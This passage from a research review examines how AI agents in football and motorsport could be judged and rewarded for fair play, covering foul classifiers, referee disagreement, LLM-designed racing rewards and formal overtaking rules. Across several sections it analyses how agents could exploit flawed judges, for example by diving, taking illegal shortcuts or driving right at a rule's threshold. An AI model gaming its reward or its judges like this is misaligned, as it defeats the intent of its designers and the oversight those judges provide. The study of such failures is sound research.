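The top of the fraction adds up view i's similarities to all the views, including itself. The bottom adds up these totals for every view, so the weights sum to 1. VARS multiplies each view's list of numbers by its weight and adds the results. Two classifiers take the resulting list as input. One gives a probability for each of eight types of foul, and the other for each of four verdicts: no offence, foul without a card, yellow card and red card. VARS outputs the most probable answer from each.

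In the two examples shown, the distant live camera got the lowest weight, as one would hope. But the method gives more weight to views that resemble the others, so it could underweight the only camera that catches an elbow. Training might prevent this, since it can adjust which features count as similar.

On the test incidents, VARS got the type of foul right 50% of the time and the verdict 46% of the time. Going by the proportions in the 2023 data, a program that always answered "foul, no card" would get the verdict right more than half the time. The team therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each verdict, averaged over the four verdicts. Always answering "foul, no card" scores 25% on this measure. VARS scored 34%, so it had learned only a little about sanctions. Its 2,916 training incidents included only 27 red-card fouls.

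### Fifteen referees and fifteen players

The 2024 team also tested how well people judged 77 of the test incidents. The participants were 15 certified referees, each with at least 200 official matches behind him, and 15 men who had played football for at least three years. Both groups saw three camera angles at once and could replay them in slow motion for as long as they liked.

| | Matched the label for type of foul | Matched the label for the verdict | Average time per incident |
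|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 75% | 58% | 41.5 seconds |
| Referees | 70% | 60% | 38.0 seconds |
| VARS | 60% | 51% | 0.12 seconds |

The differences between referees and players were small enough to be due to chance, although referees were more confident in their verdicts. People did better than VARS on both questions, but they also had more information, since they watched the full five seconds and VARS had only one. With only 77 incidents, a different selection could easily have changed VARS's score by several points.

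The referees' 60% score measures how often they agreed with one other referee, whose opinions served as the reference labels. The remaining 40% are therefore disagreements, not necessarily mistakes. A program that copied that one referee perfectly would score 100% in the table and still disagree with a typical referee on 40% of incidents.

Held and colleagues also checked how often the referees agreed with one another. The seven who worked in their country's top league were unanimous on only 16% of the incidents and gave three different verdicts on 28%. The eight less senior referees were unanimous on 2% and gave three different verdicts on 38%. In one incident, some referees saw no offence because the defender had played the ball, while others showed a yellow card because they thought he had disregarded the danger to his opponent.

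### How much of the agreement is luck

Two referees who both rarely show cards will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree. The correction for chance, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their actual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

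Suppose that two referees watch the same 100 fouls and each shows a card for 30 of them:

| | Referee B: card | Referee B: no card |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A: card | 14 | 16 |
| Referee A: no card | 16 | 54 |

The two referees agree on 14 + 54 = 68 fouls, so pₒ is 0.68. By chance they would both show a card for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of fouls and both show no card for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.42, or about 0.24, which means their agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement.

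In the study, the average kappa was 0.213 among the referees and 0.223 among the players. This version of kappa treats all mismatches alike, so a disagreement between a yellow and a red card counts as much as one between no offence and a red card. The choice of incidents probably lowered the figures too, since referees would surely agree more often if the clips included many clean tackles.

Officials in other sports also agree less on the sanction than on the offence. *Reliability agreement in foul and penalty judgements between officials* used a version of kappa for more than two judges in the Swedish ice hockey league, and found 0.63 for which offence a player had committed but only 0.35 for the penalty. According to *High tackle headache*, rugby referees reached fair to moderate agreement on high tackles, even though there is a strong safety reason to judge them consistently.

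### Better scores, and a stricter referee

Later classifiers beat VARS on the same data. *X-VARS* (Held, Itani and colleagues, 2024) connected a video network to a language model so that it could explain its decisions. More than 70 referees wrote the training answers, with an average of 1.5 for each question about an incident. The team deliberately kept conflicting answers so that the model could learn a range of valid interpretations.

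X-VARS matched the reference verdict 62% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 35%, almost the same as VARS's. Twenty referees rated explanations without knowing who had written them, giving the model's an average of 3.8 out of 5 and human referees' 4.0. A model can evidently explain a foul convincingly and still be poor at the rarer verdicts, so persuasive explanations are not good evidence that it has learned the norm.

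An annual research contest included the same task in 2024 and 2025, and ranked entries by the average of their balanced accuracy on type of foul and on verdict. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The winning program had a balanced accuracy of 56% on verdicts but a plain accuracy of 39%. The entry with the best plain accuracy on verdicts, 55%, had a balanced accuracy of 34% and finished near the bottom.

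Red cards are about 1% of fouls in the data, but they count for a quarter of balanced accuracy on verdicts, so a program can raise its score by showing cards much more readily than referees do. Under plain accuracy, it can score well while hardly ever showing a red card. Choosing a measure therefore also sets how strict the automated referee will be, and a player trained under that referee would learn a different idea of a fair tackle depending on the measure. These are the contest's latest results on fouls, since none of the five tasks described in *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results* (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026) involves judging them.

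### General-purpose models as referees

By 2026, researchers could also put the question to general-purpose models that accept video and text, without training them on fouls. That April, *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial and four open-source models on 925 clips from 11 sports, including football, basketball, ice hockey and water polo. About 30 national-level referees wrote the questions. A second referee labelled each clip independently, and a senior referee settled any disagreement, so the answer key reflects discussion among referees.

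Each clip has seven multiple-choice questions (6,475 in all), covering whether there was a foul, which foul it was and why, what the penalty should be and why, who was involved, and when it happened. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, answered 61% correctly, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 scored within about a percentage point of it. The models were good at recognizing that something had happened and who was involved. They were right only about half the time on the reasons for a decision, and the best of them did no better than that on timing. These scores are from the spring of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

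Adding the soundtrack raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 61% to 77%. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because a referee can also hear a collision. But Xu and colleagues found their clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so the soundtrack will often contain much of the answer. They acknowledge that commentary and referees' gestures may give models a shortcut.

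The test most relevant to training a player used separate clips without fouls. The team counted how often two models reported a foul anyway, both when the questions were neutral and when their wording suggested an offence. The models could always answer that there was no foul or no penalty.

| | Is there a foul? | Which foul? Neutral / suggestive | Which penalty? Neutral / suggestive |
|---|---|---|---|
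| Gemini-3-Flash | 38% | 64% / 77% | 58% / 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 42% / 60% | 57% / 75% |

For one ordinary body check, Gemini described a penalty signal that the referee never gave. An agent that lost reward each time such a judge reported a foul would be penalised for much clean play, and could avoid this only by staying away from opponents. GT Sophy stayed away from opponents when its engineers penalised every collision heavily.

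### Looking up past cases

If referees cannot agree on a verdict, a program might do better to show them similar incidents and let them decide. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (Jacobus, Sait and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test of this, built from the VARS incidents. The program receives a clip of a new foul and should rank 2,916 past incidents with useful precedents first.

A good precedent has to match a foul in more than appearance. The same sliding tackle may earn a routine free kick in midfield but be much more serious in the penalty area, where it stops a likely goal. Two elbowing fouls filmed from opposite ends of the pitch can look quite different and still be good precedents for each other. To build the answer key, the team used the existing labels and referees' written explanations to pick up to five candidates for each new foul. One researcher then compared the clips and approved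 2,751 of 3,518 pairs. This left 693 fouls with at least one approved precedent each, and an average of about four.

The best program put an approved precedent among its first ten results for 4.6% of the fouls, compared with 1.35% expected from picking ten clips at random. Larger versions of the same models did no better. Fine-tuning one model on the labels for foul type, offence and severity made it clearly better at finding incidents with the same labels, but it barely improved at finding precedents, and its first result was an approved precedent less often than before. These three labels do not capture much of what makes one foul a useful guide to another.

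In one pipeline that used VARS to narrow the search, VARS misclassified an elbow as a "challenge", so the pipeline discarded every past elbowing incident before comparing any of them with the new one.

The score of 4.6% probably underestimates how useful the results would be, because the researchers had reviewed only about five of the 2,916 incidents for each foul, and a good precedent that nobody had reviewed counted as a miss. The answer key is also uncertain. When a second member of the team reviewed 502 of the pairs, the two reviewers agreed on 67%, with a kappa of 0.238. That is close to the agreement for the invented referees above, and not much better than the agreement on verdicts. Asking for precedents seems to have moved the disagreement from whether a foul was a yellow card to whether two fouls are of the same kind.

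*SoccerRef-Agents* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines precedents with the written rules. One model writes a description of the video, and the system uses it to look up passages from the Laws of the Game and similar incidents in a file of 184 well-known cases. Other models summarise the results, and a final one gives the verdict. The team reports better decisions than general-purpose models make by themselves. An engineer could correct such a system by adding a case to the file, which is easier than retraining a classifier. But the system depends on the first description, and if that omits an elbow, for example, the search is unlikely to find the right cases.

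### Whose view should a player learn?

Weak agreement between referees can have two causes. Some referees may have overlooked the point of contact, in which case pooling all their opinions should remove some of the mistakes. Or they may all have seen the same thing but disagree about how far playing the ball excuses the danger, in which case a majority vote adopts the more common view without resolving the disagreement. Kappa does not distinguish between these causes, so an engineer cannot use it to find out which problem the data has.

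Suppose that 15 referees watch a late tackle, and eight give a free kick without a card while seven show a yellow card. An engineer wants to deduct 1 point from the player's reward for a free kick and 5 for a yellow card. If the deduction follows the majority, the player loses 1 point, but would lose 5 if a single referee switched to a yellow card. A player trained this way has an incentive to look for tackles that just under half of referees would punish with a card.

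Using the average penalty removes this sudden jump. The tackle's penalty becomes (8 × 1 + 7 × 5) / 15, or about 2.9 points, and it rises steadily as more referees object. But if a red card carries 20 points, a tackle that 13 referees would punish with a plain free kick and two with a red card gets about 3.5 points. The two penalties are similar, although only the second tackle may have put someone in danger of a serious injury. An engineer who worries about that could base the penalty on the most severe verdict that a fair number of referees support. Because even the top referees often split three ways, this would heavily penalize a large share of tackles, and the player might stop tackling.

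The average of referees' verdicts is probably the best starting point, with extra weight on any verdict that implies danger. But the VARS data can't provide this average, because each incident has only one referee's label. The X-VARS answers come closer and show that referees disagree, but 1.5 opinions per question are far too few to estimate what share of referees holds each view. To estimate the split on a tackle to within about ten percentage points, an engineer would need about 100 referees to watch it. Each incident would need fewer referees if the program could pool opinions on many similar ones, but it would again need to know which fouls are similar.

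### What a player could get away with

All of these systems judge matches between people, and researchers do not appear to have used any of them to train an AI player. Existing football agents learn from hand-written rewards. The simulated team in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) starts with points for goals, possession and passes, and small deductions for crowding together or leaving the pitch. The designers of the goalkeeper in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) consulted a professional goalkeeper, and penalised needless movement because their agent never tired and could exploit that to save more shots.

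The closest thing to a rule about fouls is in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its small robots lose reward for moving towards an opponent less than a metre away. This rule, much like the contact penalties in Gran Turismo, is based on distance and direction, and it does not depend on whether the robot was going for the ball.

If someone rewarded a player using a model like VARS, the player might learn to exploit the model's known errors. In 2023, Held and colleagues found that VARS often confused tackles with dives, which are very rare in the data. A player that benefited from free kicks could therefore learn to fall over. VARS also had trouble recognising red-card fouls. If it classified most of them as yellow-card fouls, the penalty for an assault would usually be no greater than for a clumsy tackle.

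VARS also considers only about one second at a time. Human referees can show a yellow card to a player who keeps committing small fouls, but VARS has no record of what the player did five minutes earlier. The 2023 team also suspected that its model used the position on the pitch to estimate how likely a card was. Position does matter to referees, but a model that relies on it too much would teach the player where on the pitch a bad foul is unlikely to earn a card.

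More footage of human matches would help the learned judge with rare events such as red cards and dives. It would help less with tricks that an AI player invents during training, because no human footballer has had a reason to try them against this judge. Sony AI's engineers had this problem with their hand-written rules of blame, and a learned judge would also have gaps, which would be harder to find by reading the code. The obvious remedy is to have referees regularly label clips of the AI player's current behaviour and to retrain the judge on them. The referees would still disagree about many clips, but they would probably notice if the player had learned to fall over deliberately.

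## From a written instruction to a reward: automated reward design in Gran Turismo

GT Sophy's engineers wrote and adjusted its reward by hand over several years. It might be easier to describe the norm in words and have a language model write the reward. Ma, Seno and colleagues tried this in Gran Turismo 7 (*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, 2025). Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept it vague so that it would not contain their own ideas about what a good reward looks like.

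### How the search works

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a list of the quantities the game can report, with a comment explaining each. The prompt does not include the game's code, so the model has to rely on its prior knowledge of cars and racing. It first describes a few reward components in English, then writes them in Python and gives each a weight. A program runs the code on random inputs and returns any errors for the model to fix. The model writes ten candidate reward functions in this way.

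A filter keeps five of the ten candidates, and the team trains an agent on each. Fully training an agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. These trial agents get a fifth of that training, or roughly two days each, so discarding five candidates first saves a lot of computing.

Next, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that accepts both images and text, compares the five agents in all ten pairs. It receives each agent's first lap or first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, in 15-second clips with the game's data for every frame, and writes a comparison for each pair of clips. For each pair of agents, a language model then reads all the comparisons and picks the better agent, with no ties allowed. The team ranks the agents, in effect by their number of wins.

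Finally, a person, always one of the authors in this study, watches the top agent and comments on its driving. The next round's prompt includes the comment, the winning reward function and a record of how much reward each component contributed during training. After four rounds, the team trains new agents in full on the last winning function. The fourth comment comes after that function is written, so only the first three can affect the result.

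### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The filter uses a measure that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced to check a reward function against somebody's preferences. A trajectory is a record of what an agent observed and did. The trajectory alignment coefficient takes pairs of trajectories that a judge has already compared and counts how often the reward function favours the same one. In the version that Ma and colleagues used, it is

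σ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A value of 1 means the reward function agrees with every comparison, −1 means it disagrees with every one, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The original version also corrects for ties.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a total reward of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose the passenger would rather stay parked than take that risk, but otherwise agrees with the ranking. The four cases form six pairs. The two rankings match on five pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the engineer changes the reward for a crash to −100, the risky trip is worth −1 on average and the coefficient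 rises to 1. The engineer can find this mistake without training an agent.

In the Gran Turismo study, the filter had no comparisons to use in the first round, and each round added only ten, so it had just 30 in the fourth. When Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 comparisons from all their runs, they found that the coefficient needed about 100 to predict clearly better than chance which reward function would produce the preferred agent. They concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

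Ten comparisons are too few to identify the better candidate reliably. Suppose one candidate would agree with the judge 70% of the time in the long run and another 60%. After ten independent comparisons, the better candidate has the higher coefficient only about 60% of the time. After 100, it does so over 90% of the time. The actual comparisons were less informative than independent ones, because each set of ten involved only five agents.

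People seem to get more out of a small number of comparisons than the Gran Turismo filter did. In a 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners 15 compared pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and asked them to adjust the reward's weights. When practitioners could see the coefficient, agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% when they could not. But the practitioners could also watch the clips and think about which weight to change, whereas the filter used only the coefficient.

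Even with more comparisons, a reward function can have a coefficient of 1 and still contain a loophole. The coefficient measures how the function ranks trajectories that already exist, but an agent trained on that function will try things nobody has recorded.

The 2026 study also turned the coefficient into a training objective and used it to learn the reward weights for the aggressive and timid Gran Turismo agents. The objective gives little influence to comparisons that the reward function gets badly wrong, since these may be human errors or depend on context that the reward's terms do not capture. This is sensible when the labels are noisy, but stewards' judgements of fault often depend on such context, so the method could treat some of the most informative comparisons as noise.

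### What the language model wrote

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* summarises 200 of the generated functions by category instead of printing their code. Each percentage below is the share of these functions that contained a term in that category.

| | GT Sophy's reward | Generated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the track | Distance gained (100%); bonus for finishing (15.5%) |
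| Track limits | Penalty for time with a tyre off the course | Penalty for leaving the track (100%); penalty for passing while off it (3.5%) |
| Other cars | Flat penalty for any contact; further penalty that tries to determine fault | Penalty for collisions or reward for driving without them (100%) |
| Passing | Reward for gaining on nearby rivals, penalty for losing ground | Reward for passing without a collision (59%); for a better race position (58.5%); for closing on the next car (8.5%) |
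| Steering | Two penalties for abrupt or frequent changes | Penalty for jerky driving (91%) |
| Path | No separate term | Reward for staying near the centre of the track (55%) |
| Walls | Penalty for hitting one | No separate category |

The model produced most of the same reward components as the engineers, but none of its categories assigns fault. The reward for passing without a collision is the closest to a rule of etiquette. Only seven of the 200 functions penalised overtaking off the track, although this is one of the clearer offences in motorsport. More than half rewarded staying near the centre of the track, which is odd because racing drivers use its full width.

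The weights caused at least as much trouble as the choice of terms. The team could adjust the weights of nearly any generated function so that its rewards on recorded drives almost perfectly matched those of the best function. It did this for two runs that had gone badly and retrained the agents. One agent improved. The other finished higher than before but collided more, even though its reward function now almost matched a good one on the recordings.

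*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* suggests a way to avoid settling every weight in advance. The agent's reward is

r = r_task + Σᵢ θᵢ rᵢ

where r_task is the reward for the main task, each rᵢ rewards one aspect of style, and θᵢ is its weight. Training uses many different values of θ and tells the agent which ones apply, so a person can change them afterwards and watch the effect. If a language model had chosen good terms but poor weights, a person could then correct the driving without another round of training.

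### Ten valid runs out of ten

The team ran the full search ten times, always with the same Mercedes racing car on the Lake Maggiore circuit. It also ran two simpler versions ten times each. One generated a single reward function per round and had a person comment on the resulting agent, as the earlier system Text2Reward does. The other kept the full search but replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

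To test the final agents, the team started them last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. It measured how many seconds each agent spent in contact with other cars and how many it spent off the course. It then trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among them. The team treated any agent that exceeded either limit as invalid and counted it as finishing last.

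| | Full search | One candidate per round | Full search without human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs that beat GT Sophy's average place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5% averaged 549. The search can produce an agent faster than GT Sophy, though not reliably.

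With ten runs each, the difference between ten valid agents and eight could easily be luck, but the difference between ten and three is very unlikely to be. Whether the agents met the limits seems to have depended mostly on up to three short comments from one person.

However, the version without a person also received a different kind of feedback. The team instructed the language model to summarise the agent's driving objectively, without calling any behaviour good or bad, whereas a person who sees an agent cutting corners can object. In the experiment, neutral descriptions were a poor substitute for the author's comments, but a model allowed to criticise might have done better.

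The team also asked for agents that drive in reverse or drift as much as possible, "while otherwise obeying standard motorsport rules". One run was enough for each. Success is much easier to recognise in these tasks, since anyone can see whether a car is driving in reverse.

### How well the model judged

To check the vision-language model's choices, the team asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents under the same instruction. These people did not know which agents the model had preferred, and at least two of them judged each pair.

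| | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. People judged from video alone, but the model also used the game's data and did much worse without it. Both OpenAI models are now well behind the best available, so a current model might do better.

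A judge who always gives the majority's answer can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement between people is not the upper bound for the model that Ma and colleagues describe. If all pairs were equally hard, two people who agree 78.5% of the time would each give the majority's answer about 88% of the time. The upper bound would then be about 88%, and the model would be further below it than the table suggests.

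The bigger problem is that the question combined speed with sportsmanship, and nobody asked the people or the model to judge fairness separately. The agents were only partly trained and probably differed a good deal in basic skill, so the people and the model may have agreed mainly on which car drove better.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a study of robots walking among people, leaves a similar doubt. In it, 54 people and a vision-language model chose among three or four possible paths in each picture. The model's top two choices included the most popular human choice in most cases, but two random picks would do so half the time with four paths and two thirds of the time with three.

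Comparing agents in pairs has one advantage over asking a model to judge each incident. Xu and colleagues found that general-purpose models report fouls in clean play. If a model makes this mistake equally often for both agents, the errors should largely cancel out. They will not cancel if the model reports more fouls wherever cars are close together, because the comparison will then be biased toward the agent that keeps its distance.

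### Seconds of contact

The claim that all ten runs produced well-behaved agents depends on the two time limits. Contact time is counted regardless of who caused the contact. If the limit were five seconds, an agent that spent four seconds pushing rivals out of the way would be valid and keep its finishing place, but one that spent six seconds pinned against a car that had hit it would be moved to last.

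The team added time off the course as a measure after seeing agents gain an advantage through illegal shortcuts, which contact time does not detect. But time off the course only measures where the agent itself goes, so an agent that forces a rival off the track can still score perfectly on both measures.

The team's selection of races may also have hidden some bad driving. The team recorded 100 races per agent and kept the middle half by performance, to allow for the built-in drivers' varying behaviour. An agent that causes a serious crash will often finish badly, which removes that race from the results. Excluding such races is reasonable for estimating an agent's usual speed, but stewards judging a driver's conduct would count them.

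The limits also depend on GT Sophy being a good standard. The team adapted its procedure from Lee and colleagues, who had based their limits on a human champion, but it used another AI agent, GT Sophy, which it describes as complying with all standard racing rules. However, stewards had penalised an earlier version of GT Sophy in both of its 2021 events.

The agents also did not race against people in these tests. The built-in drivers all run the same kind of program, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, so races against them cannot show how an agent would treat a nervous beginner or someone who retaliates.

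Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sportsmanship is hard to measure and that human experts typically judge it in agents meant for release. They defend their two measures as a systematic substitute and note that other racing studies also use collision time. They add that their limits favour GT Sophy, since its own agents pass by definition. That advantage makes the three wins over GT Sophy more convincing, but it does not make collision time a better measure of fairness.

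Sony AI's staff know what the measure leaves out. In Sony AI's 2026 history of the project, researcher Alisa Devlic describes penalties after contact as "very contextualized and subjectively decided by human judges". Yet the same history illustrates the automated system with the instruction "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions", which is close to what the study measured but differs from the norm the study asked its agents to follow.

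A fairer test would have asked the ten people who compared agents for the agreement test to also watch contacts from the final races and say who, if anyone, was to blame.

### Other models that judge driving

*Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has since tested directly whether models can divide the blame for road accidents as percentages, using dashcam-style video and written information about the accident. GPT-5 came within ten percentage points of the reference answer in 79% of cases, but in one example it blamed the wrong party. If a reward penalises whoever is more at fault, even a small error can penalise the wrong driver, such as estimating one driver's share of the blame at 45% instead of 55%. The study also used a language model to label its training data, so a model trained on these labels would learn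 to reproduce another model's assignments of blame.

*DriveJudge* (2026) evaluates driving with a vision-language model that can use a rule-based score but can also override it when the situation justifies an exception. In one case, DriveJudge gave full marks to a manoeuvre that the standard score heavily penalised. The study does not use these judgements to train drivers.

Other systems do use a model's judgements in training. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a driving model proposes several paths and a vision-language model picks one. The method uses these picks to make pairs of better and worse examples for further training. The picks were about 8% closer than the driving model's first choices to the paths people liked best, but they raised the score based on human ratings by only 1%. Training on the pairs raised that score much more.

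*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a model turns the camera image and a written goal into two lists of numbers, and the agent's reward increases with their similarity. This gives feedback at every step, but a single image of two cars touching rarely shows who caused the contact. Timing can be a problem even with video. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), which trained a driving-game agent on a model's labels, warns that the event, the labelling model and the agent must all work at compatible scales of time and space. For example, the model might never label a brief tap that happens between two frames.

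In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) use the vision-language model only to identify facts about the scene. A separate program then applies rules from the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority. The reward favours actions that comply with these rules and stay close to an expert's driving. So far the team has tested this on recorded data from a simulator. If the model misidentifies the facts, the reward will still be wrong, but an engineer can check whether the mistake is in the facts or in the rule.

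## Racing rules written as formal constraints

A program can check the driving without a model to judge it if it can measure where the cars are and the rules are exact enough. In 2022 such rules barely existed for cars fighting over position. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues knew of no rigorous rule for what two duelling cars may do (*A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing*, 2022). The driverless competitions Roborace and F1TENTH made the car behind mainly responsible for avoiding a crash and required the car in front not to "provoke" one.

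"Provoke" needs as much interpretation as "unfairly". Reiter and colleagues made it exact by giving each car a different assumption about the other. The car behind assumes the leader will keep its speed, while the leader assumes the car behind will brake as hard as it can, so the leader may move anywhere that leaves its rival time to stop. This reading lets a leader cut across a faster car if an emergency stop would prevent the crash. Many racing drivers would call that dirty driving, and later projects wrote rules against it.

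### Two rules for the car in front

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, wrote two rules that apply only to the defender. Both depend on a definition of blocking. The defender blocks the attacker at a given moment if it is further along the track and

|e_D − e_A| ≤ W

Here e_D and e_A are the distances of the defender and the attacker from the centre line, with opposite signs on opposite sides, and W is the width of a car. The two cars then overlap sideways, so an attacker that kept to its line at a higher speed would run into the defender.

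The one-motion rule lets the defender move across once to block the attacker. The defender breaks it if the attacker is unblocked, then blocked, then unblocked, then blocked again.

The enough-space rule protects a faster car that is trying to pass along the edge of the track. The defender breaks it by blocking the attacker after a moment at which:

- the attacker was unblocked
- the attacker was more than 1.5 metres per second faster
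- the attacker's centre was within one car's width of the edge

These rules are easy to check after the event but hard to use in planning. Software that plans a car's path usually makes many small adjustments and keeps those that raise a score. A yes-or-no rule rarely helps it choose between adjustments, because moving the car by a centimetre nearly always leaves the answer unchanged.

### Intentions first, then paths

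Huang and colleagues solved this by planning at two levels. At the upper level, the cars take turns choosing to aim for a line 1 metre left or right of the centre. Each car chooses three times, which makes 64 possible sequences. The planner explores these with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations, mostly following the choices that have worked best so far.

At the lower level, the planner turns a sequence of intentions into paths for both cars over the next six seconds. Each car tries to follow its chosen line at close to its top speed, and the cars' centres must stay at least 1.8 metres apart. The planner improves one car's path while holding the other's fixed, then swaps them, and repeats until the paths settle. The result approximates a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which neither car could do better by changing only its own path. It is "generalised" because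 each car's path also restricts the paths open to the other.

The paths show who ends up ahead and whether the defender broke a rule, so the upper level can now score the sequence. The defender's score is

1.1 × own progress − attacker's progress − 15 × violation

where progress is in metres, and violation is 1 if the defender broke a rule and 0 otherwise. The attacker's score has no such penalty.

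Huang and colleagues describe the rules as constraints, but they are implemented as a fixed penalty for breaking them. In the simulations on a straight, ignoring the one-motion rule improved the defender's final position by about 6 metres on average, so a penalty of 15 was enough to deter it. If an illegal block were worth 20, the planner would break the rule despite the penalty, much as Willie Young did with his deliberate foul in the 1980 FA Cup final.

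### Rivals have to know the rule too

The simulated attackers could reach 12 metres per second and the defenders only 10. Huang and colleagues ran simulations from 50 random starting positions on a straight and 50 in a corner, and varied which drivers took the rules into account. For example, to simulate an attacker that wrongly expects the defender to obey the rules, they computed the attacker's best plan as if both cars obeyed, then let the defender respond without any penalty for breaking them.

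These are the results on the straight. A positive lead means that the attacker got past.

| Who takes the rule into account | One-motion rule: attacker's lead | Violation rate | Enough-space rule: attacker's lead | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.1 m | 4% | −2.1 m | 16% |
| Both | +4.3 m | 0% | +1.5 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.1 m | 94% | −2.1 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.1 m | 0% | −0.5 m | 0% |

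Under the one-motion rule, a defender's obedience did not help an attacker that did not know the rule. The attacker expected the defender to block again, concluded that passing was impossible, and so never made the second move that would have obliged the defender to let it through. The enough-space rule sometimes helped an attacker that did not know it, because a car could qualify for protection just by staying in its lane.

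The violation rates also show that foul counts can be misleading. A defender that ignored the one-motion rule had a violation rate of 4% against an attacker that gave up and 94% against one that kept trying, although it ignored the rule in both cases. A clean record can therefore mean that rivals have stopped challenging a driver, and this may also be true when a study of racing agents reports few collisions.

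These results come from two simulated cars that each plan rationally with exact information about the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tree search works poorly with more cars or longer plans.

### A difference of 20 centimetres

Suppose each car is 2 metres wide and the defender is ahead throughout. The table gives the sideways distance between the cars' centres at four moments in two versions of the same duel.

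| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | One-motion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3.0 m, unblocked | 1.0 m, blocked | 2.1 m, unblocked | 1.0 m, blocked | Broken |
| Second version | 3.0 m, unblocked | 1.0 m, blocked | 1.9 m, blocked | 1.0 m, blocked | Kept |

The two versions differ by 20 centimetres at one moment, and a spectator in the grandstand would see no difference between the swerves. In the first, the attacker briefly has 10 centimetres to spare beside the defender, and in the second the cars overlap by 10 centimetres. The rule penalises one defender but not the other, though neither left a usable gap at that moment.

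An exact rule still has advantages. Two programs with the same position data will always give the same verdict, whereas the football referees did not always agree. Drivers can work out the verdict before they act, which is how the attackers in the simulations knew that a second move was worth trying. If a verdict looks absurd, an engineer can find the number that caused it and change it.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker counts as unblocked only when the gap exceeds 2.5 metres, a defender can repeatedly let the gap grow to 2.4 metres and close it again without breaking the rule. A smaller threshold would turn harmless wobbles into offences. A planner that searches for the best legal move has an incentive to drive right at the threshold, as GT Sophy did with its engineers' hand-written rules about fault. The engineer could make the penalty grow gradually with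 the size of the second move, but drivers would then lose the clear line between legal and illegal moves that made the rule useful.

A more serious flaw is that the formula does not account for which car moved. The gaps would also be 3.0, 1.0, 2.1 and 1.0 metres if the defender drove straight while the attacker tucked in behind it, pulled out and tucked in again. Under the formula, the defender would then have broken the one-motion rule without moving sideways at all. An attacker could do this on purpose, and a defender trying to avoid the penalty would have to get out of its way. The engineer could add a condition that the defender must itself have moved sideways, but would then have to specify how far, and relative to what line on a curving track.

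Real cars also cannot place themselves this precisely. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size driverless car from the Technical University of Munich. On its fastest pre-qualifying lap, the car stayed within 1 metre of its planned path except in one corner. A car with errors of that size cannot reliably choose between a gap of 1.9 metres and one of 2.1.

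The enough-space rule has a similar cutoff in Huang and colleagues' settings. Their track is 5.8 metres wide and their cars are 1.8 metres wide. An attacker on its intended line, 1 metre from the centre, is therefore 1.9 metres from the edge, which is 10 centimetres too far from it for the rule to protect the attacker. Some simulated attackers must have been closer to the edge, because the rule did affect the results. Probably no one meant to exclude the others, but writing an exact rule settles hard cases in advance, often before anyone has looked at them.

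### Right of way

In August 2025, Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, set out a simplified overtaking regulation based on those of real driverless competitions. It has three parts:

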